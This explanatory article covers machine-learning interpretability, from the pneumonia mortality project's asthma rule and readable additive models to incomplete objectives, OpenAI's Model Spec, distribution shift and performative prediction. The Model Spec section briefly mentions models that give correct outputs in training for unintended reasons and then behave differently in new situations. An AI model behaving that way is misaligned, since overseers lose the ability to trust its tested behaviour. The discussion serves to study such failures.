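# Interpretability as a response to incomplete problem formulation and to mismatch between training and deployment

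## Prediction tasks, test scores and the pneumonia model that raised the question

In machine learning, interpretability is the ability to explain or present a model in terms a human understands, though this is a working definition and researchers disagree about whether it is adequate. A machine-learning model is a program that makes predictions using a rule fitted to examples, and that rule may consist of thousands or billions of numbers that mean nothing to a reader. Zachary Lipton, in 2016, and Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim, in 2017, argued that people ask for interpretability largely because of two gaps: the quantity a model is trained to optimise leaves out things people care about, and people use the model under conditions that its training data did not represent. A 1990s hospital project to predict which pneumonia patients would die shows both gaps.

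### Training, testing and use

A developer starts with examples that each pair inputs, such as a patient's age, temperature and blood tests, with a known outcome. Training adjusts numbers in the model, called parameters, to minimize a formal objective, a formula that measures how far the predictions fall from the recorded outcomes. If y is 1 for a patient who died and 0 for one who survived, and f(x) is the model's output on inputs x, a common objective is the sum of (f(x) − y)² over all the training examples. The formula uses only the inputs, the outputs and the recorded outcomes.

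A model with enough parameters can do well on its training examples by memorising them. Developers therefore keep some examples out of training and score the finished model on this held-out test set. The usual score for predictions of risk is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For a model that predicts the risk of death, the AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who died has a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen survivor. An AUC of 1 means a perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The held-out examples usually come from a random split of one data set, so the score measures how well the model predicts further cases from the same source. Deployment means using the model on new cases and acting on its predictions.

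### Kinds of explanation

In this field, an explanation is an account, given to a person, of why a model produces an output or how it behaves in general. One way to get explanations is to build an inherently interpretable model, which the developer restricts to a form people can read directly, such as a short list of rules, a small decision tree or a weighted sum of a few inputs. The alternative is to train whatever model predicts best and then use a separate method to produce a post hoc explanation of it. Because a post hoc explanation is separate from the model, it may not agree with it.

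Explanations also differ in how much they cover. A local explanation covers one decision, such as why the model gave a particular patient a 30% risk of death, while a global explanation covers the whole model, such as how predicted risk changes with age across all patients. Among post hoc methods, feature attribution scores each part of the input by its contribution to the output, and concept-based methods measure how strongly a concept that people have a name for, such as stripes in a picture of a zebra, influences the output.

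### The pneumonia project

In 1987 American hospitals admitted more than 900,000 people with pneumonia, at a cost of over three billion dollars. Many patients with mild cases would have done as well at home, more cheaply and in more comfort. The Cost-Effective Health-Care project, a group of physicians and computer scientists centred on the University of Pittsburgh, wanted a model to help doctors identify these patients. For this purpose, *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight methods on the records of 14,199 patients from 78 hospitals. Clinicians chose 46 findings, including asthma, that a doctor would typically have soon after a patient arrived. The researchers trained the models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352, of whom about 11% had died.

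Their main measure, which followed the intended use, was the share of patients who died among the 30% a model rated safest and predicted would survive. This error rate was below 1.5% for all eight models, and when the researchers varied the share of predicted survivors between 10% and 60%, the models' error rates stayed within one percentage point of each other. The test gave little reason to prefer one model to another, but the models differed in how easily a person could see how they worked. The neural network, which passes its inputs through layers of simple computing units, had about 600 weights, and Cooper and colleagues noted that it was hard to inspect what such a network had learned or to correct it with medical knowledge that the data lacked.

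Another of the methods learned rules. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) gives an example: if the patient is younger than 23 and the oxygen pressure in the blood is above 47.5, predict low risk. On one of the project's data sets, the rule learner also produced the rule that made the project famous, HasAsthma(x) ⇒ LowerRisk(x), meaning that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma are less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports this rule; its first author, Rich Caruana, had worked on the project's neural networks. Neither the 1995 nor the 1997 paper mentions the rule.

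Caruana (2017) later recalled in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that the team took the rule to the doctors at the next project meeting. The doctors considered asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, but they thought the rule probably described a true pattern in the data. In their judgement, hospitals admitted most asthmatics with pneumonia at once, often straight to intensive care, and people with asthma may also notice trouble with their breathing early and seek help sooner. The care was so effective that fewer of them died. Caruana does not report that anyone checked this explanation against treatment records, but it is hard to think of a more likely one.

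So the pattern held for patients who had received the usual care, but the predictions were meant for deciding who should receive that care. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 11 in 100 pneumonia patients die overall, that 8 in 100 asthmatics die when hospitals treat them aggressively, and that 25 in 100 asthmatics would die if doctors sent them home. A model that predicts 8% for asthmatics is correct about the hospitals in the database, but a doctor who followed it would send asthmatics home, where 25% would die. A model that predicts 25% would protect them but do worse on the held-out test, because the asthmatics in the test set also went to intensive care. Adding more patients from the same hospitals would not help, because the asthmatics among them would have received the same aggressive treatment.

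Cooper and colleagues had written down the assumption behind the plan, which was that a patient with a very low probability of death in hospital would also have a very low probability of death at home. They needed this assumption because their database held only inpatients and because randomly assigning patients to home or hospital would be unethical. They could therefore state the weakness in general terms without a readable model, and they proposed to test the finished aid in a trial that would randomise clinicians to have access to it or not. The asthma rule revealed a specific group, patients with asthma, for whom the assumption probably failed, before any patient was at risk.

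### Why the team set the neural network aside

Caruana and colleagues inferred that the network had made the asthma mistake, without observing it. They reasoned that if the rule learner had found the pattern, the more accurate network must have found it too. They could have fixed this mistake by retraining the network without asthmatics, dropping the asthma input, or altering the recorded outcomes of asthmatic patients, but they rejected the network because they did not know what else it had learned. In their hypothetical example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also receive aggressive treatment, and the network would then have recommended sending them home. The project used logistic regression instead, which converts a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability. Logistic regression had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but the error was in a single weight, which a person could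 set to zero or change from negative to positive.

Caruana and colleagues report that the neural network had an AUC of 0.86 against 0.77 for logistic regression on one data set, but led by only about 0.02 on the 14,199 patients. Choosing logistic regression probably sacrificed less accuracy than the first comparison suggests. The larger gap matches the figures in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005), which studied a different group of 2,287 patients and predicted a broader outcome that included severe complications and some intensive care admissions as well as death. In that study, logistic regression scored 0.829 with half of the training data and 0.774 with all of it, a drop the researchers thought was possibly due to the way they had selected its variables. A rule learner scored 0.851, which was not significantly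 below the network's 0.863.

The rules were less transparent than the story may imply. A person could read any single rule, but each rule set in the 1997 study held between 90 and 427 rules, and the prediction came from a weighted vote among those that applied to the patient. Caruana also reports that the rule learner produced no rules about chest pain or heart disease, where a similar problem was later found.

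### A readable model without the loss of accuracy

Two decades later Caruana and colleagues went back to the 14,199 patients, with the same division into training and test sets, and fitted a generalised additive model. This is a form that statisticians developed in the 1980s, and it extends logistic regression. If p is the probability of death, logistic regression sets the logarithm of the odds, log(p/(1 − p)), equal to a constant plus a weight times each input. A generalised additive model replaces each of those products with a curve:

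log(p/(1 − p)) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

The curve for age can stay flat until 50, rise steeply after 66 and level off near 90, a shape that a single weight could not represent. Because the model adds the curves together, a reader can plot each one and see what that input contributes, whatever the values of the other inputs.

Some inputs interact. In these data, for example, cancer raised the risk most in the youngest patients. Caruana and colleagues therefore used a version of the model, called a GA2M, that adds a few terms of the form fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ). Each depends on two inputs, and a reader can view it as a heat map. The procedure fits the single-input curves first, ranks all possible pairs by how much of the remaining error they account for, and keeps the best. Here it kept 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs, so the model had 56 terms in total.

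The AUC on the test patients was 0.858 for this model and 0.854 for the version without pairs. Logistic regression reached 0.843, while random forests and LogitBoost, which both combine many decision trees, reached 0.846 and 0.849. The researchers themselves call the differences small. Their comparison did not include a neural network trained on the same patients, though Caruana later described the new model as equal to the best networks of the 1990s. On this problem, at least, making the model readable did not visibly reduce its performance. The inputs were 46 findings that clinicians had picked and named, which suits a model of this kind because each input means something to a reader, unlike a single pixel of a photograph.

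The model's second graph, for asthma, showed a lower risk for patients who had the condition. The graphs use a log-odds scale. The average patient's risk of about 10% corresponds to log odds of −2.2, and a term that adds 1 raises this to −1.2, a risk of about 23%. The fitting procedure centres every term to average zero over the training patients, which lets an editor delete a term without shifting the model's average score. For asthma, the researchers proposed either deleting the term or having an expert redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. The data include too few untreated asthmatics to show how far to raise it, so the size of the correction has to come from medical knowledge. Deleting the asthma term may leave part of the problem in related terms, such as those for wheezing or chronic lung disease.

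Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk of death. Caruana and colleagues again suspected that early and aggressive care was the reason, but wanted further investigation before anyone edited those terms. The graph for heart rate had an odd shape because 91% of the patients had a recorded rate of zero and none had a rate between 40 and 120. The database stored both normal and missing values as zero. A note in the 1997 paper had already documented this, and the graph drew attention to it again. Small jumps in risk at ages 67 and 86 were harder to interpret. The first might reflect retirement and a change of insurance, and the second a difference in how doctors treat the very old, but either might be an accident of the fitting. Because the model records correlations, a reader who sees a strange curve still has to find out what produced it.

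Reading every graph also becomes impractical as models grow. For a second task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, the same method produced a model with more than 4,000 terms. For this model, the researchers used local rather than global explanation, showing the six terms that most raised the predicted risk for each of three patients. Such a list helps a doctor see why a patient scored high, but it would have missed the asthma problem because the asthma term lowered the predicted risk.

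In *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling*, Caruana (2017) asks whether an imaginary model trained on a million patients, with an AUC of 0.95 on the test set, is safe to use. He answers that it is not until a human expert can understand and edit it. The pneumonia case supports at least the first half of that answer. Caruana points out that an insurer setting aside money for pneumonia patients should want asthma to lower the predicted risk, because patients with asthma will go on receiving the usual care. A hospital deciding whom to admit needs asthma to raise it. The model, the data and the test score are the same for both. Did the person reading the model supply a part of the goal that was missing from the objective, or the knowledge that using the model would change the conditions under which its predictions were true?

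## Incomplete problem formulation as a reason for interpretability

On one reading of the pneumonia case, the doctors who saw the danger in the asthma rule supplied a part of the goal that was missing from the objective. The general form of this argument comes from *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017), which traces the need for interpretability to "an incompleteness in the problem formalization". This means that the formal statement of a task, which a computer can optimise and score, leaves out something people want from the system.

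### The argument in steps

Doshi-Velez and Kim do not number their premises, but their reasoning comes to this:

1. People want a system to be safe, fair or otherwise acceptable as well as accurate.
2. For some tasks nobody can write these further criteria out in full, so the formal problem is incomplete.
3. Training pursues only what the formal problem contains, and a test score measures only that, so neither can establish that the system meets the missing criteria.
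4. An explanation presents the system's reasoning in terms a person understands.
5. A person who follows the reasoning can judge whether it is sound by the missing criteria, including criteria that this person could not have written down beforehand.

Conclusion: where the formal problem is incomplete and mistakes matter, explanations are a way to make the effects of the gap visible.

Doshi-Velez and Kim support premise 2 by pointing out that nobody can list every test a semi-autonomous car would have to pass, or every hidden factor that might make a credit score discriminatory. Premise 3 nearly follows from the definition of a score, since two models that make the same predictions on the test set get the same score, however they reached those predictions. The argument depends most on premise 5, which is a claim about human psychology.

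The argument shows only that explanations are one way to expose a gap. In a later article, *Machine Learning Techniques for Accountability*, Kim and Doshi-Velez list interpretable models alongside open data, open code and inspection of a model's outputs. The 2017 paper also discusses when explanation is "necessary", but its premises do not establish necessity without also assuming that nothing else exposes the gap.

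### Incompleteness and uncertainty

A system can be ignorant of many things without its formal problem being incomplete. Doshi-Velez and Kim give the example of a missile whose position a computer estimates by combining several sensors. The estimate will be somewhat wrong, but engineers can calculate how wrong it is likely to be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one radar measures the distance to the missile with a typical error (a standard deviation) of 300 metres and another with a typical error of 400, and that the two errors are independent. The best combination weights each reading by the inverse of its variance, which is the square of its typical error. The variance of the combined estimate is then

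1 / (1/300² + 1/400²) = 57,600

which corresponds to a typical error of 240 metres. A third radar would reduce it further. Nobody knows exactly where the missile is, but everybody knows how large a margin to allow.

Now suppose both radars measure from a base whose position on the map is wrong by two kilometres. The calculation is unchanged and still gives a typical error of 240 metres. The formal problem does not include the map, so further readings from the same base will not reveal the mistake.

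Doshi-Velez and Kim contrast quantified variance, which comes from sources such as a small data set or limited sensors, with unquantified bias. In statistics, the average squared error of an estimate is its variance plus the square of its bias. Variance measures how much the estimate differs from one sample to another, and bias is a constant shift away from the truth. More data of the same kind reduces the variance but not the bias. Their example of unquantified bias is the effect of using domain knowledge to select a model. A researcher who prefers the model that fits her understanding of medicine shifts the result by an amount that nobody calculates.

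The incompleteness of a problem formulation depends on the task and on what the people who wrote the formulation knew and could express, so it can change as people learn more. For example, once someone suspects that a map is displaced, a surveyor can measure the displacement and engineers can correct for it. Some gaps may never close, such as the one between a formula for fairness and everything people mean by the word.

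### What is missing in the five cases

Doshi-Velez and Kim illustrate incompleteness with five kinds of case. In one, a scientist fits a model in order to learn something, but the formal problem has no definition of knowledge, so training rewards accurate prediction rather than understanding. They argue that the best the scientist can do is ask for explanations that people can convert into knowledge. She needs these explanations for their own sake, not to check the model, because even a faultless model would not by itself give her the knowledge she wanted.

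Safety problems are incompletely formulated because developers lack a complete list of the situations in which the system might fail. They cannot test every possible input, and they may also be unable to flag every undesirable output. Only the second difficulty concerns the goal. Even with a clear goal, such as not hitting pedestrians, test drives cover only a tiny part of what can happen on a road. How much of the list is missing also varies. An engineer may have specific sensor readings to check, such as those that would take the car ten centimetres off the road, or may want assurance about safe urban driving in general without having a list. Doshi-Velez and Kim hypothesize that these needs call for different explanations.

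A problem formulation can omit ethical requirements because people cannot express them precisely or have not thought of them. A lender may want to treat loan applicants fairly but find fairness too abstract to encode. It can add protections for particular groups and still miss a bias that it never considered. Doshi-Velez and Kim give the example of gender bias in word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words according to how people use them in large bodies of text. Nobody intended to include this bias, and it became apparent only afterwards. They also remark that researchers who formalised fairness and privacy made rapid progress without needing interpretability. This is compatible with the case for interpretability if a formal definition captures part of what people mean by fairness and explanations address the rest.

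When objectives are mismatched, the algorithm optimises a proxy objective, a measurable quantity that stands in for the real goal. A clinical system may optimise for lower cholesterol but leave out one factor, whether patients will keep to the treatment. An engineer who wants to build a better car may train a model to predict engine failures, which covers only a small part of her goal.

The remaining case is a trade-off between goals, such as between privacy and accurate prediction or between privacy and non-discrimination. Even when each goal has an exact definition, the formal problem lacks a rule for how much of one to give up for the other, and people may have to decide case by case.

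### The cholesterol example in numbers

Doshi-Velez and Kim give the cholesterol case in a sentence, without figures. The numbers here are invented.

| Treatment | Reduction in cholesterol when taken | Share of patients who take it | Average reduction over all patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| B | 30% | 80% | 24% |

Let r be the reduction among patients who take a treatment, let a be the share of patients who take it, and assume that the others get no benefit. A health service wants to maximise r × a, which favours treatment B, but a program whose objective contains only r recommends treatment A. If half the patients take A, then treatment B is the better choice whenever more than two thirds take B.

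A developer could easily arrive at such an objective by training the program on a trial in which nurses supervised every dose, so that the recorded outcomes describe only patients who took the treatment. Testing on held-out patients from the same trial would confirm the program's predictions, and a larger trial would confirm them more precisely. The objective would omit adherence because of what the developer chose to measure. If the developer had instead recorded the cholesterol of everyone who received a prescription, the outcomes would have reflected adherence without anyone having to specify it.

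A feature attribution would not help a doctor notice that the program ignores whether patients take their treatment. It might correctly show that the patient's last cholesterol reading counted most in favour of A, followed by age, but it lists only the inputs the model uses, so it cannot show that one is missing. A more useful explanation would state that the program recommends A because it predicts a reduction of 40%, against 30% for B, that both figures are for patients who took every dose, and that no information about side effects, the number of daily pills or missed prescriptions affects the ranking. The doctor could then see which quantity the program compares, but would still have to know that many patients stop taking A, and think of it at that moment. A what-if question would be more direct. If the doctor asks what the program would recommend if only half the patients took A, and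 the answer stays the same, the omission is hard to overlook.

Much of this explanation describes the objective. If the manual had plainly stated what the program maximises, the doctor would have learned the most important part without any method for looking inside the model. The asthma error was easier to catch because the rule contained something visibly wrong, whereas every statement in the cholesterol explanation is correct and the reader has to notice what is missing.

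Once the doctor raises the problem, the developer can measure adherence and add it to the objective, which fixes the recommendation for the average patient. But a patient who reliably takes every dose does better on A, so a program corrected with average adherence would now recommend the worse treatment for her. Her doctor would again need to know which figures produced the recommendation.

### Lipton's broader thesis

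A year earlier, Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, had reasoned in the opposite direction, inferring a gap in the problem formulation from the demand for interpretability. The usual test scores require only predictions and true outcomes. If people have both and still ask for an interpretation, Lipton concludes that they want something the scores do not measure. He argues that this demand arises when the formal objective, good predictions on a test set, does not match the real consequences of using the model.

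Lipton's examples resemble those of the 2017 paper. A hiring algorithm should serve productivity, ethics and legality together, but nobody can write a function that measures ethics. Medical researchers may want to find causes, as with smoking and cancer, but training only minimises error, which a model can do with correlations alone. In the later version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton adds that if people could easily encode such goals, they might put them into the objective function and consider the problem solved. The adherence term in the cholesterol example is easy to encode in this way, unlike ethics in hiring.

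The thesis is broader than the incompleteness argument because it also covers models that have a well-stated goal but were trained on data that do not represent the conditions of use, as when an online shop adds products and its customers' tastes change. Lipton also uses the thesis to criticize the literature. He argues that anyone who calls a model interpretable should be able to name the objective that the interpretation serves, and he found that few papers did so.

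A demand for interpretability is a good but inconclusive sign that the problem formulation is incomplete. Lipton observes that a person may feel more at ease with a model they understand even if the understanding serves no obvious purpose. A formulation can also be incomplete without anyone asking for explanations, because people may not have noticed the problem.

### Recognising a fault without having specified it

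Premise 5 requires people to recognise violations of a standard they could not state. Sometimes they clearly can. Nobody on the pneumonia project had written down that asthma must not lower the predicted risk, yet the doctors understood the danger once they saw the rule. An explanation can also reveal a pattern that is hard to notice in single outputs. A predicted risk of 8% for one patient looks unremarkable, but doctors have reason to question a rule that lowers the predicted risk for every asthmatic.

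Doshi-Velez and Kim draw support from psychology, quoting a 2004 remark by Frank Keil and colleagues that "explanations may highlight an incompleteness". Keil's best-known evidence comes from an experiment with Leonid Rozenblit, described in *Understanding, fast and shallow*. Participants rated on a seven-point scale how well they understood how 48 items, such as zips and can openers, worked. They then wrote step-by-step causal explanations for four of the items, answered a question that required understanding the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. When they rated themselves again, their ratings fell. People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts such as national capitals, film plots, or procedures such as cooking pasta.

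The result supports premise 5 less than it seems to. Rozenblit and Keil's participants discovered gaps in their own knowledge by trying to produce explanations. With an interpretable model, the software supplies the explanation, and the person who should notice the gap only reads it. Reading could even have the opposite effect. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, an essay from 2026, suggests that people may overestimate their understanding more when they are given a shallow explanation and believe it is deep.

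Doshi-Velez and Kim also cite the psychologist Tania Lombrozo, whose 2006 review, *The structure and function of explanations*, calls explanations "the currency in which we exchange beliefs". She argues that when people explain something, they draw on their earlier beliefs and narrow the possibilities to those that fit. In one experiment she reviews, children and adults learned that cars of a particular colour and size used less fuel. They credited the size and disregarded the colour, although the evidence did not distinguish between the two. People were more likely to take colour seriously when the experimenters suggested that it might matter by affecting the driver's mood.

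The same process would let a doctor catch the asthma rule but miss a fault in an input she has no beliefs about. It can also mislead her. Lombrozo warns that explanations people generate from false beliefs can perpetuate error, so a reader with a mistaken theory of a disease may reject a true pattern in the model and approve a false one. Premise 5 is therefore plausible where the reader has the missing knowledge but has not put it into the formal problem, and much weaker where nobody has that knowledge.

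This objection may not apply to scientific understanding, because the scientist is not checking a model against something she already knows. In another review, *The Instrumental Value of Explanations*, Lombrozo finds evidence that seeking and evaluating explanations helps people discover and confirm useful theories, and so indirectly improves prediction and control. This is a good reason for a scientist to want an explanation, but it differs from wanting one to expose a fault.

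### Trade-offs between known goals

The trade-off case fits the argument worst. Doshi-Velez and Kim observe that the exact dynamics of a trade-off may be unknown even when both goals are fully specified. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hospital can run a model at a setting where 90% of its predictions are correct and an attacker could identify 5% of the patients in the training data, or at a stricter setting where the figures are 86% and 1%. A developer can train the model at ten settings, measure both quantities and plot the trade-off curve, so not knowing the curve is uncertainty in Doshi-Velez and Kim's sense.

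Something is still missing after the plot. To choose a setting automatically, the hospital would need a single objective such as

accuracy − λ × share of patients identifiable

where λ says how many points of accuracy one point of privacy is worth. Moving to the stricter setting costs four points of accuracy and gains four of privacy, so it is the better choice if λ is above 1 and the worse one if λ is below 1. If nobody can agree on λ, the objective really is incomplete. But no explanation of the model will supply λ, however clear it is. The hospital needs the plot and a decision about values. An explanation could help in a narrower way, by showing that the model relies on a sensitive item in the records that barely improves its predictions, in which case the hospital could drop that item and give up little.

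### When no explanation is needed

Doshi-Velez and Kim think a system does not need interpretability if unacceptable results have no significant consequences, or if people have studied the problem well enough, and validated the system in enough real applications, to trust its decisions even though it is imperfect. Their examples are ad servers, postal code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance, which they say all "compute their output without human intervention".

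A program that refuses loans automatically also works without human intervention, so the absence of human intervention cannot be what justifies the exemption. Postal sorting qualifies because a misread code only delays a letter, and the error comes to light when the letter arrives at the wrong place. Aircraft collision avoidance can qualify only through validation, because its failures can kill people. Its goal of keeping aircraft apart without too many needless alarms is easy to state, and engineers can test a device against very large numbers of simulated encounters.

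The example supports the exemption only in part. The collision-avoidance system that airliners have carried for decades issues advice, and in most aircraft the pilots carry it out. In July 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, and 71 people died. The devices on board had issued compatible instructions, for one crew to climb and the other to descend, but an air traffic controller had told the first crew to descend, and they followed him. The device's calculation was sound, but the wider system lacked a sufficiently clear rule for pilots who receive contradictory orders. An explanation of the calculation would hardly have helped a crew with seconds to act. The aviation authorities responded by stating explicitly that pilots should follow the device. Validation can therefore replace explanation, but it has to cover the people who use the system as well as the software.

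An exemption from the need for interpretability can also lapse. The statistician Roger Peng responded to the paper within weeks of its first appearance. In *When do we need interpretability?*, Peng (2017) accepts that people don't much care how a film recommendation is made if the viewer likes the film. He objects that this holds only until something goes wrong, when people need to know which part of the system to change. A developer, however, has to choose between a readable and an unreadable model before anyone knows whether the exemption will last.

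### A specification that relies on judgment

The 2017 argument was mainly about prediction and decision systems. Specifying a complete objective is even less feasible for today's language models, which answer questions and carry out long tasks on instruction. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which describes in ordinary language how it wants its models to behave. The company trains its models towards the Spec and evaluates them against it, but the Spec is not itself the formula that training optimises. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which announced the October 2026 revision, explains that models need to understand human intentions and values so that they can use good judgment in "situations their instructions don't explicitly address".

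A longer document would not remove the need for judgment. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) contrasts "helpful and safe" behaviour with mathematics, where success can be tested objectively and intelligence can often replace detailed rules. What counts as "helpful and safe" depends on context and on values about which people disagree. OpenAI also compares the Spec to a constitution, which cannot anticipate every case and needs later rulings to fill it out. Here a developer is stating premise 2. Premise 3 also applies, because the tests OpenAI has released, which cover as many of the Spec's statements as possible with a small number of examples, can only check a model against what somebody has written down.

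OpenAI's revised Model Spec rests on five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) finds all five reasonable but points out that they often conflict. He also complains that in many of the new examples every consideration favours the same answer, so they do not show what the model should do in a hard case. As in the hospital's choice between accuracy and privacy, the document names the goals but leaves much of their relative weight open.

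Doshi-Velez and Kim rely on a person to read an explanation and notice what the objective lacks, whereas OpenAI's Spec gives part of this work to the model, within limits. A passage that Mowshowitz quotes warns that a model which follows instructions only literally fails "in the cases its users or governors did not fully anticipate". It warns equally against a model that privately decides what somebody really wants. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that the user may regret it, but should leave the decision to the user. Mowshowitz also reports that the Spec requires the model to make its actions legible to its overseers and to flag its disagreements with them.

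The case therefore supports the claim that some objectives are hard to state completely, but it leaves open how much explanations help. It also gives another reason to want them. OpenAI lists several causes of unintended behaviour, including models that produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations. A model could do this even if its objective were complete and its test score perfect, and the fault would appear only once conditions changed.

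## How deployment comes to differ from training

Even when the objective is complete, developers compute the training loss and test score on cases they have already collected. A hospital, bank or shop will use the model on new cases, which may differ in kind.

### Two expected losses

Let x stand for a model's inputs and y for the label, the outcome it should predict. A probability distribution P describes the cases that the training data represent, and another distribution Q describes the cases that arise in use. If ℓ(f(x), y) is the loss when model f receives x and the truth is y, the model has two expected losses:

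R_P(f) = E_P[ℓ(f(x), y)] under training conditions

R_Q(f) = E_Q[ℓ(f(x), y)] under deployment conditions

Here E means the average over all the cases a distribution could produce, in proportion to their probability.

A held-out test averages the loss over a sample from P, and this average approaches R_P(f) as the sample grows. If a model is right 90% of the time, a test on 1,000 cases has a standard error of about one percentage point, and a test on 100,000 cases has a standard error of about a tenth of a point. The larger test measures performance under P more precisely but gives no further information about Q. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, compare a good test result to a contract that covers only the model's average performance on future data from P.

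Without some link between P and Q, the gap between the two losses can have any size. Researchers therefore sort mismatches by what stays the same. The probability of a case splits up in two ways,

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x) = P(y) · P(x | y)

where P(y | x) is the probability of a label given the inputs, and any of these factors can change.

### Changed inputs, label frequencies and relations

When only P(x) changes, the model receives unfamiliar inputs, or familiar ones in new proportions, but the correct output for each input stays the same. An eye clinic that buys a new type of camera sees the same diseases in pictures that look different. The patients can also change. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* tracked a model that warns of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, as Covid-19 arrived. The model raised alerts for 9% of patients per day three weeks before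 each hospital system's first Covid case and for 21% three weeks after it, although the number of patients had fallen by 35%. These figures count alerts rather than errors, so some of the additional alerts may have been correct.

Staff cannot easily guess which changes will matter. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment*, a 2025 study of hospital data, found no shift when two hospitals moved to a more sensitive version of a common heart test, but found one when another hospital changed how often it ordered a different kind of test. Models from academic hospitals worked in community hospitals, but not the other way round.

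Label frequencies, P(y), can change between training and deployment even when patients with the same diagnosis look the same in both. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) examined chest X-rays from three American hospital systems and found pneumonia in 34.2% of images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York but only 1.0% of those from Indiana. Suppose a model flags 80% of images with pneumonia and 10% of those without it at both sites. Pneumonia would then be present in 81% of flagged images at Mount Sinai but only 7% in Indiana. The AUC would be the same at both sites because it compares pairs of one sick and one healthy patient, so a developer who reports only the AUC would not notice the change.

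When P(y | x) changes, the same input implies a different outcome. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin cancer classifier that relied heavily on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around lesions they thought cancerous. In the training data, a lesion without ink was probably harmless. In use, the classifier would see lesions before any doctor had marked them, so the absence of ink would mean nothing. The asthma rule in the pneumonia project had the same weakness, because asthma patients' low risk depended on treatment they might not have received if the prediction had guided their care. P(y | x) can also differ between hospitals that define the label differently. Mount Sinai's high pneumonia rate may be partly due to its labelling, which counted cases where the radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

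### Predictions that change the outcome

A bank that expects a customer to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. The deployment distribution then depends on the model. If θ stands for the model's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution that results from using the model, the relevant quantity is the model's expected loss on D(θ), called the performative risk.

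Organisations usually respond to such changes by retraining. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the effect of retraining with a biased coin, and their example also fits the bank. Suppose that 70% of risky customers default before the bank uses any model, and that each percentage point a prediction is above 50% raises the true default rate by 0.2 points. A model that predicts 70% raises the rate to 74%. The retrained model predicts 74%, which raises the rate to 74.8%. With further retraining, the prediction and the default rate converge to 75%. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the loss function is well behaved and outcomes do not react too strongly to the model, and that it can fail to converge otherwise.

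A model whose predictions match outcomes is not necessarily good for customers. In this example, if safe customers mirror the risky ones, the model with the lowest squared error predicts an 83% chance of default for risky customers, although only 77% of them then default. Overstating the risk pushes outcomes closer to certainty, which makes them easier to predict.

In medicine the same effect can hide harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a cancer centre that wants to give less radiotherapy to dying patients, so it reserves treatment for those whom a model expects to live longest. The model predicts survival from tumour growth rate. As an example with invented numbers, suppose half the patients have fast-growing tumours, and that when everyone was treated, 50% of these patients and 70% of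 the others survived for six months. The model's AUC is 0.60. Under the new policy, patients with fast-growing tumours go untreated. Their survival falls to 30%, because such tumours respond better to radiotherapy, while the model's AUC rises to 0.70.

A calibration check, which compares predicted probabilities with observed frequencies, would show that 30% survived where the model predicted 50%. But a beneficial model also changes outcomes and so becomes miscalibrated. In the setting van Amsterdam and colleagues analyse, a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment has changed nothing, and is therefore useless for decisions. Explaining the model would not reveal the danger either, because the explanation would be that fast growth lowers expected survival, which is true and which doctors already know. Finding the danger requires asking how treatment affects each group.

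### People who game the model

People may also change their own inputs once they know what a model rewards. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* gives the example of American credit scores, which are meant to predict whether a person will repay a loan. The inputs include the debt ratio and the number of accounts in good standing. A borrower who owes $3,000 on a credit limit of $6,000 has a ratio of 50%. If the bank agrees to double the limit, the ratio drops to 25%, though the borrower is no better able to repay. Opening more accounts can also improve the score without making the borrower better able to repay. As more people do this, a low ratio becomes weaker evidence that a borrower will repay.

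Interpretability can make this problem worse. FICO, the company behind the best-known credit score, trains its models with logistic regression and gives interpretability as a reason. It also acknowledges that people can manipulate their ratings. A readable model helps reviewers find inputs that are easy to manipulate, but it also helps applicants find them. How much this matters depends on the input. A borrower can improve a record of late payments only by starting to pay on time, which is what the lender wants.

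### Many models with the same score

So far the model has been fixed and the world has changed around it. Training adds a further source of trouble, because many different models can fit the same data equally well. Let F be the set of models that a training procedure could return. For a small margin ε, the near-optimal models are

F* = { f in F : R_P(f) ≤ lowest R_P in F + ε }

D'Amour and colleagues call a procedure underspecified when F* contains many models. The held-out test cannot distinguish between them, so which one the developer gets depends on arbitrary details. This is harmless if all the models in F* behave alike in deployment.

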